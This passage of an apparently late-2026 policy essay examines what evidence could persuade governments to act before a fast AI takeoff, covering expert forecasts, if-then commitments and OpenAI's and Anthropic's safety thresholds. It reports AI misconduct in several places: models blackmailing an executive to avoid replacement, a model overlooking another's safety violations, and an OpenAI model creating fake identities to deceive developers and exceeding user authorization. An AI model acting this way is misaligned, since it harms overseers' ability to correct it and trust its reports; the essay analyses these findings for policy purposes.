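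However, actual harm had helped make the government receptive to the forecast. Days earlier, attackers had broken into the systems of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, apparently with the help of AI. Burnham also responded much more firmly to that attack than to the forecast. He ordered an investigation and a review of every department's defences, and promised to pass a bill requiring essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. The response to the danger of losing control of AI consists of a new Cabinet committee, some of the £500 million that the Budget set aside for AI testing and cyber defence, and a proposed agreement.

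Britain has set no date for an AI law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants common international principles first, although a parliamentary committee called for comprehensive legislation in September. *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026) reported that month that Britain had not signed a Finnish-led declaration in favour of human control and mandatory measures before release. Burnham hopes to get a compact on common principles at the G20 summit in November 2027. If AI progress stays at twice its historical pace, almost two years' worth of ordinary progress will happen before then. Burnham acknowledged that governments might have to start on safeguards sooner.

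#### The warning in Qiushi

Two weeks before Burnham spoke, the Chinese Communist Party's main theory journal, Qiushi, published 青原 (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (roughly, "How to meet the real challenges of global AI governance"). 青原 warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals people did not expect and could even threaten human survival.

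According to jacquesthibs's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. It may still be the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. The essay contains no call to slow down, and the passage on survival comes at the end of a long paragraph that also covers deepfakes, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons. However, the Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) had reported in September that Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the dangers Anthropic's researchers were warning about.

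The essay also makes a version of this argument about timing. It argues that countries take years to negotiate a single technical standard, that endless discussion without a decision has become common, and that governments often respond to a risk only after it has spread widely. A follow-up, Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), proposes firm red lines and permanent human control, but also room for companies to experiment. Because rival countries will not agree on everything soon, it recommends that they build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

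That advice is sensible for ordinary diplomacy, but in a fast takeoff it would leave the most dangerous subjects until last. Trump and President Xi Jinping at least began with a harder subject when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and his Treasury secretary said they wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. China's account was short and added little detail.

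## What evidence could change minds before a takeoff

Binding measures against risks that nobody has yet observed would probably take stronger evidence than governments have had so far, and in a fast takeoff it would have to arrive before the danger does. Evidence that could persuade a government in time has to pass four tests:

1. It arrives early enough to act on.
2. Outsiders can check it.
3. It would be unlikely if the danger were not real.
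4. A non-specialist can grasp it.

Few kinds of evidence pass all four tests. A catastrophe would pass the last three but would come too late to help. A company's private forecast may come years early, but nobody outside the company can check it. A technical paper may convince every expert in the field but mean nothing to a senator.

### How far evidence should move someone

The third test is the easiest to get wrong. People tend to ask whether a piece of evidence fits their theory, and forget to ask whether it would fit the opposite theory just as well. If a result is three times as likely in a world where the danger is real as in one where it isn't, it should triple the odds:

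**new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the evidence is if the danger is real**

Suppose someone gives a danger a 5% chance, which is odds of 1 to 19. Evidence that is three times likelier if the danger is real raises the odds to 3 to 19, or about 14%. Evidence that is twenty times likelier raises them to 20 to 19, or about 51%. The same evidence does much less for someone who starts out nearly certain that there is no danger:

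| Starting belief | After evidence 3 times likelier | After evidence 10 times likelier | After evidence 20 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 14% | 34% | 51% |
| 25% | 50% | 77% | 87% |

Two people can also disagree about the ratio for the same evidence. When the head of an AI company warns that AI may become uncontrollable, one listener thinks he would hardly say so unless he believed it. Another thinks companies exaggerate the dangers to make their products sound powerful, and would have expected the warning whether or not the danger was real. For the second listener the ratio is close to 1, so the warning does little to change their mind.

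Likelihood ratios multiply only if the pieces of evidence are independent. If four experts separately reach a worrying conclusion, and each conclusion is three times likelier if the danger is real, the combined ratio is 81. Someone who thought the danger had a 5% chance of being real should raise that to 81%. If the four experts all based their conclusions on the same report, the ratio is still about 3, and the person should raise it only to 14%.

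### Seven kinds of evidence

The table gives a rough judgment of how the main kinds of evidence do on each test.

| Kind of evidence | Early? | Can outsiders check it? | Unlikely if there is no danger? | Easy to grasp? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured capability trends | Yes | Mostly | Not very | Fairly |
| Controlled studies of how much AI helps with dangerous tasks | Yes, if done before release | In part, since some details are too dangerous to publish | Yes for misuse, no for loss of control | Yes |
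| Laboratory demonstrations of misbehaviour | Yes | Often | Depends on how natural the set-up is | Yes |
| Real incidents | Sometimes | Only if someone discloses them | Fairly | Yes |
| Measurements from inside companies | Yes | Hardly | Fairly | No |
| Statements that cost their makers something | Yes | The cost, but often not the reasons | Depends on the cost | Yes |
| Joint expert statements | Yes | The names, but not always the reasons | Not very | Yes |

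Trends are the earliest evidence available. In *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a lecture from MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, the speaker extended a trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, which was doubling about every seven months. The trend implied that by early 2027 AI could do a full day's intellectual work with even odds of success. The speaker found this "fairly compelling", at least for anyone who believes in straight lines on such graphs. The projection was too low, since AI could finish some week-long tasks before that date. But the same trend would appear both before a fast takeoff and during years of steady, useful progress, so it can't do much to distinguish them.

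A controlled study can give firmer evidence on a narrower question. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had people write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use the model scored 63%, against 25% for those who had only the internet. The result in effect persuaded the developer, which released the model with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that they were necessary. But in a later trial by the research group Active Site, 153 novices did real laboratory work, and those with AI were no more likely to finish the whole sequence than those without it (about 5% against 7%). Writing a good plan is evidently easier than carrying it out, so a politician who had seen only one of the two studies would be misled.

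Anthropic also ran one of the best-known demonstrations of misbehaviour. In 2025 it gave models from several companies control of an email account at an invented firm, and many of them blackmailed an executive who planned to replace them. The result made headlines because blackmail is easy to understand. But the researchers had designed the scenario to leave the models few alternatives, and a sceptic can reply that any model trained on human stories would recognise where this one was heading. Less dramatic laboratory results have reached at least one head of government. The letter behind Prime Minister Burnham's warning in November described a test in which one model overlooked many of another's safety violations.

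Real incidents are harder to dismiss as staged. The break-in at Hugging Face led several dozen members of Congress to ask questions, and it seems to have influenced OpenAI too. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that the company had paused training of its most capable models by late September. Less is known about ordinary incidents. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their models did something outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most are not known to have caused harm. Without knowing how many tasks the models carried out, or how many of the cases were serious, an outsider can't say how much the number should change anyone's mind.

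METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled is the main measurement from inside a company. It changed the views of the AI Futures Project and many others who follow the field closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, asks whether people really needed three outsiders before believing what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about themselves, and thinks they should have changed their minds months earlier. He has a point, but waiting for METR was not irrational. A company that is about to sell shares has reasons to call its progress spectacular whether or not it is, so its own statements do worse on the third test than the same figure from METR.

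A statement is better evidence if the speaker gave something up to make it, because few people would do that for a claim they don't believe. The sacrifice shows that the speaker is sincere, though they may still be wrong. Jacob Coxon gave up his job to say that AI companies put competition ahead of safety, and senators who had been quiet for weeks began to act.

Joint statements are easy to understand and sign, and they can have odd effects. On 30 May 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives declared in a single sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that one AI specialist then lowered their estimate of the danger from 60% to 30%, apparently in response to this statement. The specialist thought society was more likely to slow down because so many leading figures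 had spoken up.

### Sceptics and worriers look for the deciding question

That specialist was taking part in an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would bring their views closer. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. Eleven were "sceptics", including nine superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. The other eleven were "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended or approved them.

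Sceptics and concerned participants had to forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. For eight weeks they read, argued online and talked in pairs on video calls. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical concerned participant 31. At the end, each side could summarize the other's arguments well, but the sceptics' median forecast had risen only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' had fallen from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said the reason was growing attention from policymakers.

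More argument would probably not have helped much, so the interesting part is what the participants thought *would* change their minds. Together with the researchers they came up with about 250 ideas, and they made forecasts on the most promising ones. For each question they estimated how likely a "yes" was by 2030, and how likely a catastrophe would then be. These are the medians for some of the most informative questions, and for one that turned out to matter later:

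| Question | Chance of "yes" (concerned / sceptics) | Chance of catastrophe if "yes" (concerned / sceptics) |
|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% |
| The compute needed for top results on a leading benchmark falls 100-fold within a month | 15% / 2% | 32% / 0.3% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% |
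| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI by 2100 at least a 5% chance | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% |
| AI kills large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events | 5% / 0.25% | 17% / 1.3% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% |

The first question did the most to bring the camps together, but its effect was small. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of two participants, aliased Blake and Yael, who were 22.7 percentage points apart. If METR found the dangerous abilities, the gap would grow to about 30 points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. If METR did not find them by the end of 2030, Yael would become less worried and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Averaged over both outcomes, learning the answer would close about 5% of the gap.

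The sceptics' move from 0.1% to 1% means that they would treat METR's finding as about ten times likelier if a catastrophe were coming than if it were not, which is strong evidence. The same evidence would take someone who started at 5% to 34%. The sceptics end up at only 1% because they started so low, not simply because they were stubborn. Their starting point had little to do with anything AI might do by 2030. They thought the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fate of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

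*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of what optimists and pessimists about AI said on Lex Fridman's podcast, also found that the two sides disagree mainly about causes and forecasts, and much less about morals. Evidence could in principle settle disagreements about causes and forecasts, but most of the forecasts concern events so far away that the evidence would come after the policy decisions had been made.

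Several popular kinds of evidence were even less persuasive. The median participant in both groups said it would make no difference if researchers published at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI pursuing subgoals such as gaining resources, which many safety researchers expect of any capable system. One concerned participant thought this behaviour was not very difficult to demonstrate. A sceptic expected that people would respond by not trusting AI to act on its own. Annual economic growth of 4% in the United States and a law requiring tests before release also made no difference to the median participant.

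For each camp, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like them would change their minds. The superforecasters would be swayed by other superforecasters, and the concerned participants by well-known alignment researchers, whose opinions would not move the median sceptic at all. The participants probably thought that someone whose reasoning they trusted would likely have a good reason for changing their mind, and that the reason would convince them too.

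All these forecasts about one's own future opinions are shaky. When concerned participants had ten minutes to think about AI killing growing numbers of people in two separate events, their median forecast of catastrophe after such events was 37%, well above their usual level. When they had an hour, it was 17%, below their usual level, perhaps because they had thought of the response such deaths would provoke. Even specialists could not say whether a warning shot would raise or lower their forecasts, which should worry people who hope that one will change minds.

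The second question in the table also shows that a question useful to forecasters can be of little use to a government. Nearly all participants agreed that a hundredfold gain in efficiency within a month would be a bad sign. At the recent pace of software progress, that gain would take about 30 months. If it ever happens in one month, an intelligence explosion will already be well under way.

### The questions that now have answers

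Most of the questions run until 2030, but AI has already solved novel mathematics problems. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that an OpenAI model solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in the autumn of 2026, and that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. One camp had given AI a 10% chance of meeting the question's standard by the end of the decade, and the other had given it 20%.

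The sceptics and the other forecasters in an earlier tournament at the same institute made similar mistakes. In 2022 the superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030, but it happened in 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a follow-up that year, which found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to AI benchmark results that then occurred. A sceptic could take this as a reason to trust their own long-range forecasts less, though it doesn't test them directly, since someone can be wrong about when AI will do mathematics and still be right that it won't kill everybody.

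On policy, the sceptics' forecasts look better so far. The median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that the United States would require tests of AI systems before release by 2030, and the median sceptic gave 10%. At the end of 2026, with four years left, the government has only a voluntary program.

The question about METR seems open. In October METR still rated the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as low, mainly because of limits on what the models could do. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July, but that is easier than continuing to run on the open internet while people try to shut them down.

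Two well-informed people gave the mathematical proofs as one of their main reasons for changing their minds, although the mathematics question had looked useless in 2023, before the proofs arrived. At that time, such proofs would have moved the median sceptic from 0.10% to 0.12% and made the median concerned participant slightly less worried.

### What moved Patel and Christiano

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has spent years interviewing AI researchers and had long argued that current models lacked an important ability, learning on the job. Early in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He also wrote that it would match the best experts in every field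 by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

Some of the evidence that shifted his view came from inside the companies. Besides METR's report and Anthropic's figures, he cites spending at OpenAI. The top tenth of its researchers by AI use went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 worth by the end of August. Spending measures effort rather than results, but people rarely increase their use of a tool sevenfold if it doesn't help.

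The other part was progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and a year later they struggled with problems from high-school competitions. In 2026 a model took 88 hours to solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. This alone isn't evidence about AI research, so Patel needs a further argument. Toby Ord has pointed out that AI proves things but shows very little sign of asking powerful questions or finding new fields of study. Patel accepts this but replies that AI research needs those abilities less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand, so a long list of settled conjectures is of little use to them unless it leads to new ideas, whereas AI companies want methods that make training cheaper or models smarter and don't much mind if nobody understands why they work. A system that is tireless and good at connecting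 ideas from neighbouring fields could therefore be more valuable in AI research than in mathematics.

His example is the transformer. A researcher he knows, Sholto Douglas, thinks someone could have invented it two years before the 2017 paper that introduced it, since many of the ideas already existed. If much of AI research consists of finding combinations of ideas that nobody has tried, a large number of AI agents could find them quickly. The argument is weakest on compute, because testing whether an idea helps in a large training run takes a great deal of it, unlike checking a proof.

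Paul Christiano's change of view is striking because in 2018 he was the leading gradualist, and expected weaker AI to transform the world before anything overwhelming arrived. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published on 16 November, he gives about a one in three chance that superintelligence arrives within a year if developers do not slow down. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher than 10% if developers race ahead without precautions. If companies go as fast as they can, he sees a 50% chance that things end disastrously, according to Mowshowitz's summary, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026).

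Christiano once proposed that a slow takeoff could be recognized by world output doubling in four years, which has not come close to happening. If superintelligence did arrive in 2027, it would arrive without the years of extraordinary growth that his slow takeoff involved. He has not said that a slow takeoff is now impossible, and a one in three chance still leaves other outcomes more likely. But he gave governments their best reason to expect plenty of warning, and he now thinks they may have very little.

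In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) says his view changed because of hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems within about a month, and because of METR's finding. The same two things changed Patel's view.

Christiano had joined the board of OpenAI's foundation shortly before, and sits on its safety committee. He said he was speaking as a private citizen, and that companies should stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to keep thieves out, which could take six to twelve months. A board member who calls for his own company to stop part of its central work risks his influence there, so he probably had something to lose by saying this. But he has worked on the dangers of AI for most of his career, so a warning from him is less surprising than the same warning from a sales director.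 The most informative part is that his estimate changed and he could explain why.

The proofs do well on the first two tests. They arrived before any takeoff, and computers have checked many of them. Anthropic has used Claude to cut the machine-checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, so checking is getting easier too. Non-specialists can grasp that AI solved a famous problem even if they can't follow the solution. The third test is more open to dispute, because it requires estimating how likely such proofs would be if AI research were *not* about to take off.

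Other specialists also changed their views. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was already shortening his forecasts, and he explains in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that the interview led him to shorten them further. He gives weight to Christiano's view because of who Christiano is, as participants in the adversarial collaboration expected to do. A legislator counting alarmed experts should remember that these experts share sources. The AI Futures Project, Patel and Christiano all relied on METR, and Häggström relied partly on Christiano. Their agreement is therefore stronger evidence than one opinion, but much weaker than four independent ones.

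### Why some informed sceptics stayed where they were

Ege Erdil appeared on Patel's podcast two weeks after Patel changed his mind. Erdil knew about the proofs and the METR report, but still gave only about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. His main question is whether software can keep improving on a fixed stock of chips, and neither piece of evidence directly addresses it. AI proves theorems without needing large experiments, and Anthropic's progress doubled while its compute was growing. Under the third test, Erdil would have expected roughly the same evidence if his own view were correct.

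In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers a reader called Jim, who objected that he used AI at work every day and saw nothing like what Patel described. Patel replied that he had argued for a year and a half that models can't replace office workers because they learn so poorly on the job. He thinks AI research is different because a computer can measure the results of so much of it. He may be right, but Jim's point deserves more respect than it usually gets. If superintelligence were a year or so away, people ought to notice some difference at work, so the absence of one is weak evidence against the forecast. Patel raised a similar puzzle in the interview with Christiano, where he asked why revenue growth is slowing if METR is right that progress has doubled.

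So the evidence changed the views of people who already thought that fast progress on checkable problems might carry over to AI research. People who thought that compute or messy real-world work would be obstacles had much less reason to change theirs. Both groups could be reasoning correctly from what they believed in October. Further proofs would do little to narrow their disagreement. Evidence that a company's research kept accelerating after its chip supply stopped growing would do much more, since Erdil would not expect that.

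Mowshowitz's view falls between the camps. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and worries that some people have overcorrected and now expect superintelligence next year by default. Forecasters who give an event a one-in-three chance should expect to look wrong two times out of three, and if superintelligence does not arrive, politicians may regard November 2026 as another false alarm, like GPT-2 and the 2023 letter.

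### From specialists to legislators

The joint paper by Chan and colleagues put the case to governments on 28 September, just over five weeks before METR's report. More than 20 people signed it in a personal capacity, including Pachocki, Clark, the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, and Meta vice president Dawn Song. Press coverage led with the paper's warning that "the window for action may close" once an explosion begins.

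The joint statement was unusually strong because several signatories asked for government powers that could be used against their own employers, including ways to pause or slow automated AI research. Olson also lists mandatory incident reporting, independent evaluators and safety requirements for testing powerful systems. A suspicious senator could answer that big companies often welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The paper also acknowledged that limits on compute and diminishing returns, among other things, might prevent an explosion. Admitting these doubts makes the paper more credible to specialists, but it also lets politicians who would rather do nothing quote a respectable source.

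It is hard to find any law or vote that the paper changed. The accord between the White House and six companies came a day later, too soon for the paper to have caused it. The Senate hearing the day after concerned the Hugging Face break-in. The bipartisan talks in the Senate were stalling for reasons unrelated to the strength of the evidence, such as the fight over state laws and the approaching election.

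METR's report reached a wider audience than a technical assessment usually does. By 19 November, Defense One, a publication for people who work on American defence policy, had reported that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. The article, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), had a headline about experts admitting a mistake, which is a good way to reach readers who can't judge a benchmark. Burnham's warning followed on 30 November, but it drew on his own government's institute. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails on the day Croxton's article appeared, so their meeting can't have been a response to it. Congress had still not passed a federal standard a month after METR's report, but that month began with an election, so it is a poor test of whether the report had any effect.

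No polls of legislators from before and after the two documents seem to exist, so it is unclear whether opinions moved even where laws did not. The timing of legislators' actions suggests that they respond to different things from specialists. Patel and Christiano changed their minds over measurements and proofs, while senators acted after a break-in and a resignation, which involve people and are quick to explain. That fits the earlier finding that stories engage state legislators about as well as expert information does. The evidence that best shows whether a takeoff is coming may therefore be the kind that legislators find hardest to use.

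The adversarial collaboration suggests a way around this. If people change their minds mainly when those they trust do, a Republican senator may be persuaded more by Josh Hawley's change of position than by METR's error bars, and a British member of parliament more by the hundred colleagues who have already signed a campaign's demands. Specialists would then influence policy mostly through the few politicians who take the time to understand them. This can work, but each step takes time, so the evidence is older by the time it spreads.

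Legislators may not have to change their minds as much as specialists, though. They only need to decide whether the chance of superintelligence arriving next year is high enough to justify a particular measure. The two camps in the collaboration were closer on that question than in their forecasts. One sceptic called both a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity dies "too damn high", and saw no reason for policy to differ between them.

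## Deciding the response before the evidence arrives

A sceptic and a worried researcher who disagree about how likely a danger is may still agree on what to do if it appears. Agreeing on the response beforehand shortens the policy lag. Better tests and more disclosure help in a different way, by giving earlier warning.

At ten times the present pace of progress, a capability that now looks two years away arrives in about ten weeks, far too soon for a rule that takes eighteen months to put in place. If the legislature has already passed the rule, along with a test that triggers it, officials only have to run the test, confirm the result and start enforcing. If that takes two months, the rule takes effect a week or two before the capability arrives.

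Advocates still have to persuade politicians to pass the rule while the danger is hypothetical, which is when politicians have been least willing to act. But a conditional rule is easier to accept, because someone who thinks the capability is decades away can expect the rule to impose very little burden until then.

### The parts of an if-then commitment

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a given measure if a given capability or event appears. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-then commitments for AI risk reduction* (2024). His main example concerns an AI that could stand in for an expert adviser on weapons:

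| Part | Karnofsky's example |
|---|---|
| Capability | Advising someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no expertise, so well that they have a real chance (say, over 10%) of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon |
| Test | Something quicker and safer, such as questions about chemistry and biology |
| Measure | Safeguards that determined users can't get around, and security that makes it very unlikely that terrorists could steal the model |
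| Deadline | Before the developer deploys the model, or even stores it |

The deadline is a stage of development. Unlike the fixed dates in the EU's AI Act, it comes sooner if AI progress speeds up, without anyone amending the rule. But a developer that isn't ready has to stop and wait, so it needs to start work on the safeguards long before the test is triggered.

The test is the weakest part. Ideally, researchers would give novices the AI and some basic equipment and see whether they could make the weapon, but nobody will run that experiment. Laboratory work on a harmless pathogen is a closer substitute, but it is slow and expensive. Most developers use quick tests that are easier than the real task. A model that fails an easy test is probably not dangerous, but a model that passes may not be dangerous either. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a buffer by applying the measure once a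 model seems to be getting close to the dangerous capability.

### In company frameworks and in law

Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023 and that 11 other companies had followed by early 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and writing working attacks on them without human help.

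California's SB 53 indirectly turns these promises into law by requiring developers to follow the frameworks they publish, though they choose the thresholds themselves. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. Some of the bills in Congress go further. The Sanders–Casar bill would reverse the usual order by starting with a pause and lifting it only once the rules existed.

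In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked Congress for mandatory requirements tied to capability and called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. *There is a solution to AI’s existential risk problem* describes an international treaty whose restrictions would start when a model showed a "red-line" capability. A critic quoted alongside it objects that this means racing to the brink and hoping to be able to stop there. The objection is fair if the restrictions start only at the dangerous capability itself, and less so if they start well before it, though faster progress would use up that buffer sooner.

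### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose 5% of new models have some dangerous capability, and a trigger goes off for 80% of those and 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous, and the trigger catches 40 of them. It also goes off for 95 of the 950 harmless ones. So 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30%, are correct.

If 5% of models are dangerous, even a trigger with a low error rate will produce many false alarms, because harmless models outnumber dangerous ones by 19 to 1. If 20% were dangerous, the same trigger would be right two out of every three times it fired. The trigger should therefore become more reliable as AI gets more capable and a larger share of models is dangerous, provided its error rates stay the same.

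Further tests help a great deal. Suppose every model that sets off the first alarm gets a second, independent test of the same quality, and then a third:

| Alarms so far | Dangerous models still flagged (of 50) | Harmless models still flagged (of 950) | Chance that the alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Two | 32 | About 10 | 77% |
| Three | About 26 | About 1 | 96% |

A government that waited for three alarms would miss about half of the dangerous models. The first measures should therefore cause little disruption and be easy to reverse, so that the government can take them after every first alarm, even though most first alarms are false. Closer monitoring, tighter security and a short delay are good candidates. More disruptive measures, such as a long pause, can wait for the second test.

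Whether to pause at the first alarm or wait for a second depends on how much harm a dangerous model would cause. If a pause costs $10 billion, pausing at every first alarm instead of waiting for a second means about 93 extra pauses, at a cost of roughly $930 billion. It would stop eight more dangerous models, at nearly $120 billion each. That is worth paying if each of those models would have caused a trillion-dollar disaster, but not if the harm would have been much smaller.

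The case for waiting also weakens as progress speeds up. If each round of tests takes two weeks and AI is improving at ten times its usual pace, it will make about 14 months' worth of ordinary progress during three rounds. A government might then have to take the expensive measure after a single alarm, and it should decide beforehand when it would do so. The tests are also unlikely to be independent, because a model that recognises one may well recognise all three.

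False alarms also damage credibility. Politicians who expect the first alarm to be right will remember the 95 times it was wrong, much as people remember GPT-2 as a false alarm. It would help to tell them at the start that about 70% of first alarms will be false.

### Capability triggers and economic triggers

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend matching each kind of measure to a different kind of evidence in their review of forecasting for RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Safety and security measures should respond to what AI can do, especially whether it changes a balance such as that between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity. Policies for workers can respond to the effects AI has already had on jobs and productivity.

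The case for deciding a response in advance depends on what a delay would do. A government that notices a wave of layoffs six months late can still pay benefits and fund retraining, and it will have a better idea of who needs them. If it waits for deaths before restricting a model that helps people make biological weapons, it will have missed the most important chance to act. Economic output could also look normal until a takeoff was well under way.

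Sarma and colleagues suggest two capability triggers for reassessing plans that assume a slow timetable. One is AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself, and the other is AI automating more than half of AI research. Both may be close. AI can already finish some week-long tasks. If Anthropic's figure for the share of research done with only high-level supervision kept rising as it did from March to August, it would pass 50% in January 2027, although this may not be quite the measure Sarma and colleagues mean.

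### What Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare

Chan and colleagues argue that governments should build their response to an intelligence explosion now and activate it as evidence comes in. Some of their proposals are modest enough to adopt without waiting for that evidence.

The first of these is mandatory reporting to governments and auditors. Companies would disclose how fast their algorithms improve, how much of the research AI contributes, and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. These disclosures would help settle the dispute over whether compute would hold back an intelligence explosion. Companies would also report incidents involving internal systems and explain how they decide to deploy those systems more widely.

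Reports are only as reliable as the company's own account, so the paper also suggests placing independent auditors or supervisors inside some companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has resident inspectors at power plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises national banks. Regulators could also require outsiders to evaluate a system before a company uses it internally. Existing laws mostly leave decisions about internal use to the company.

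Measures to slow or stop automated research are more disruptive to use, but a government could prepare them without using them. It could make continued development conditional on good monitoring, or limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period. It could also agree procedures with data centre operators for pausing particular research jobs, which would be far less disruptive than switching off a whole data centre. Chan and colleagues also want ways to verify that companies and countries comply with any agreement to slow down.

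Finally, governments would write emergency plans for a loss of control over AI, mass unemployment or an international crisis, and rehearse an intelligence explosion in war games. They would also learn to use AI safely in their own work so they could respond faster.

The proposals describe the response much more clearly than the trigger for it. The paper doesn't give a numerical threshold for slowing research, and leaves policymakers to weigh the trade-offs in setting thresholds. This is understandable, since more than 20 people had to agree on the text and the evidence is thin. But a government that adopted every proposal would still have to argue about when to use its powers, possibly in the middle of a takeoff. Agreeing on even a rough trigger beforehand would save some time.

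### OpenAI's two decisions about Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply its Critical threshold for the first time. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the threshold. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model whenever it acted as an agent.

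OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives an idea of how much time and computing power a response can take. The company had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored. The break-in at Hugging Face was part of the reason for the response, so it can't be attributed entirely to the threshold. OpenAI also acknowledged that it needed a broader approach than its framework provided.

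When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached Critical. The alarm had been correct, and OpenAI had acted on it before it was sure, in line with the false-alarm calculation. But OpenAI released the model less than four weeks after the alarm, and it decided for itself that its new safeguards were good enough. Under its framework, the company's leadership can reject the advice of its internal safety group, though a board committee oversees these decisions.

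OpenAI gave up more with its next decision. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within what users had authorized and one of whether it honestly reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

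In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI a fair bit of credit for scrapping the model. OpenAI announced the decision the day before its developer event, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. The decision is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a product because of a test result. But Jackson thinks it is very worrying that the decision was OpenAI's to make. The company ran the tests and set the threshold itself, and a rival with the same results could have released its model.

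On the same day, Britain's AI Security Institute reported on the version of Astra that OpenAI *had* released. In simulations, the model carried out attacks nobody had asked for more often than earlier OpenAI models did. For example, it created fake identities to deceive developers. OpenAI's safeguards may stop much of this in practice, but the finding suggests that its checks before release can miss serious problems.

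### How Anthropic's thresholds changed

Anthropic's record is longer and more discouraging. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), along with Williams and Freund's analysis, shows how often the company has revised its threshold for AI that automates AI research:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development |
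| March 2025 | Splits it in two: doing an entry-level researcher's job, and dramatically accelerating progress |
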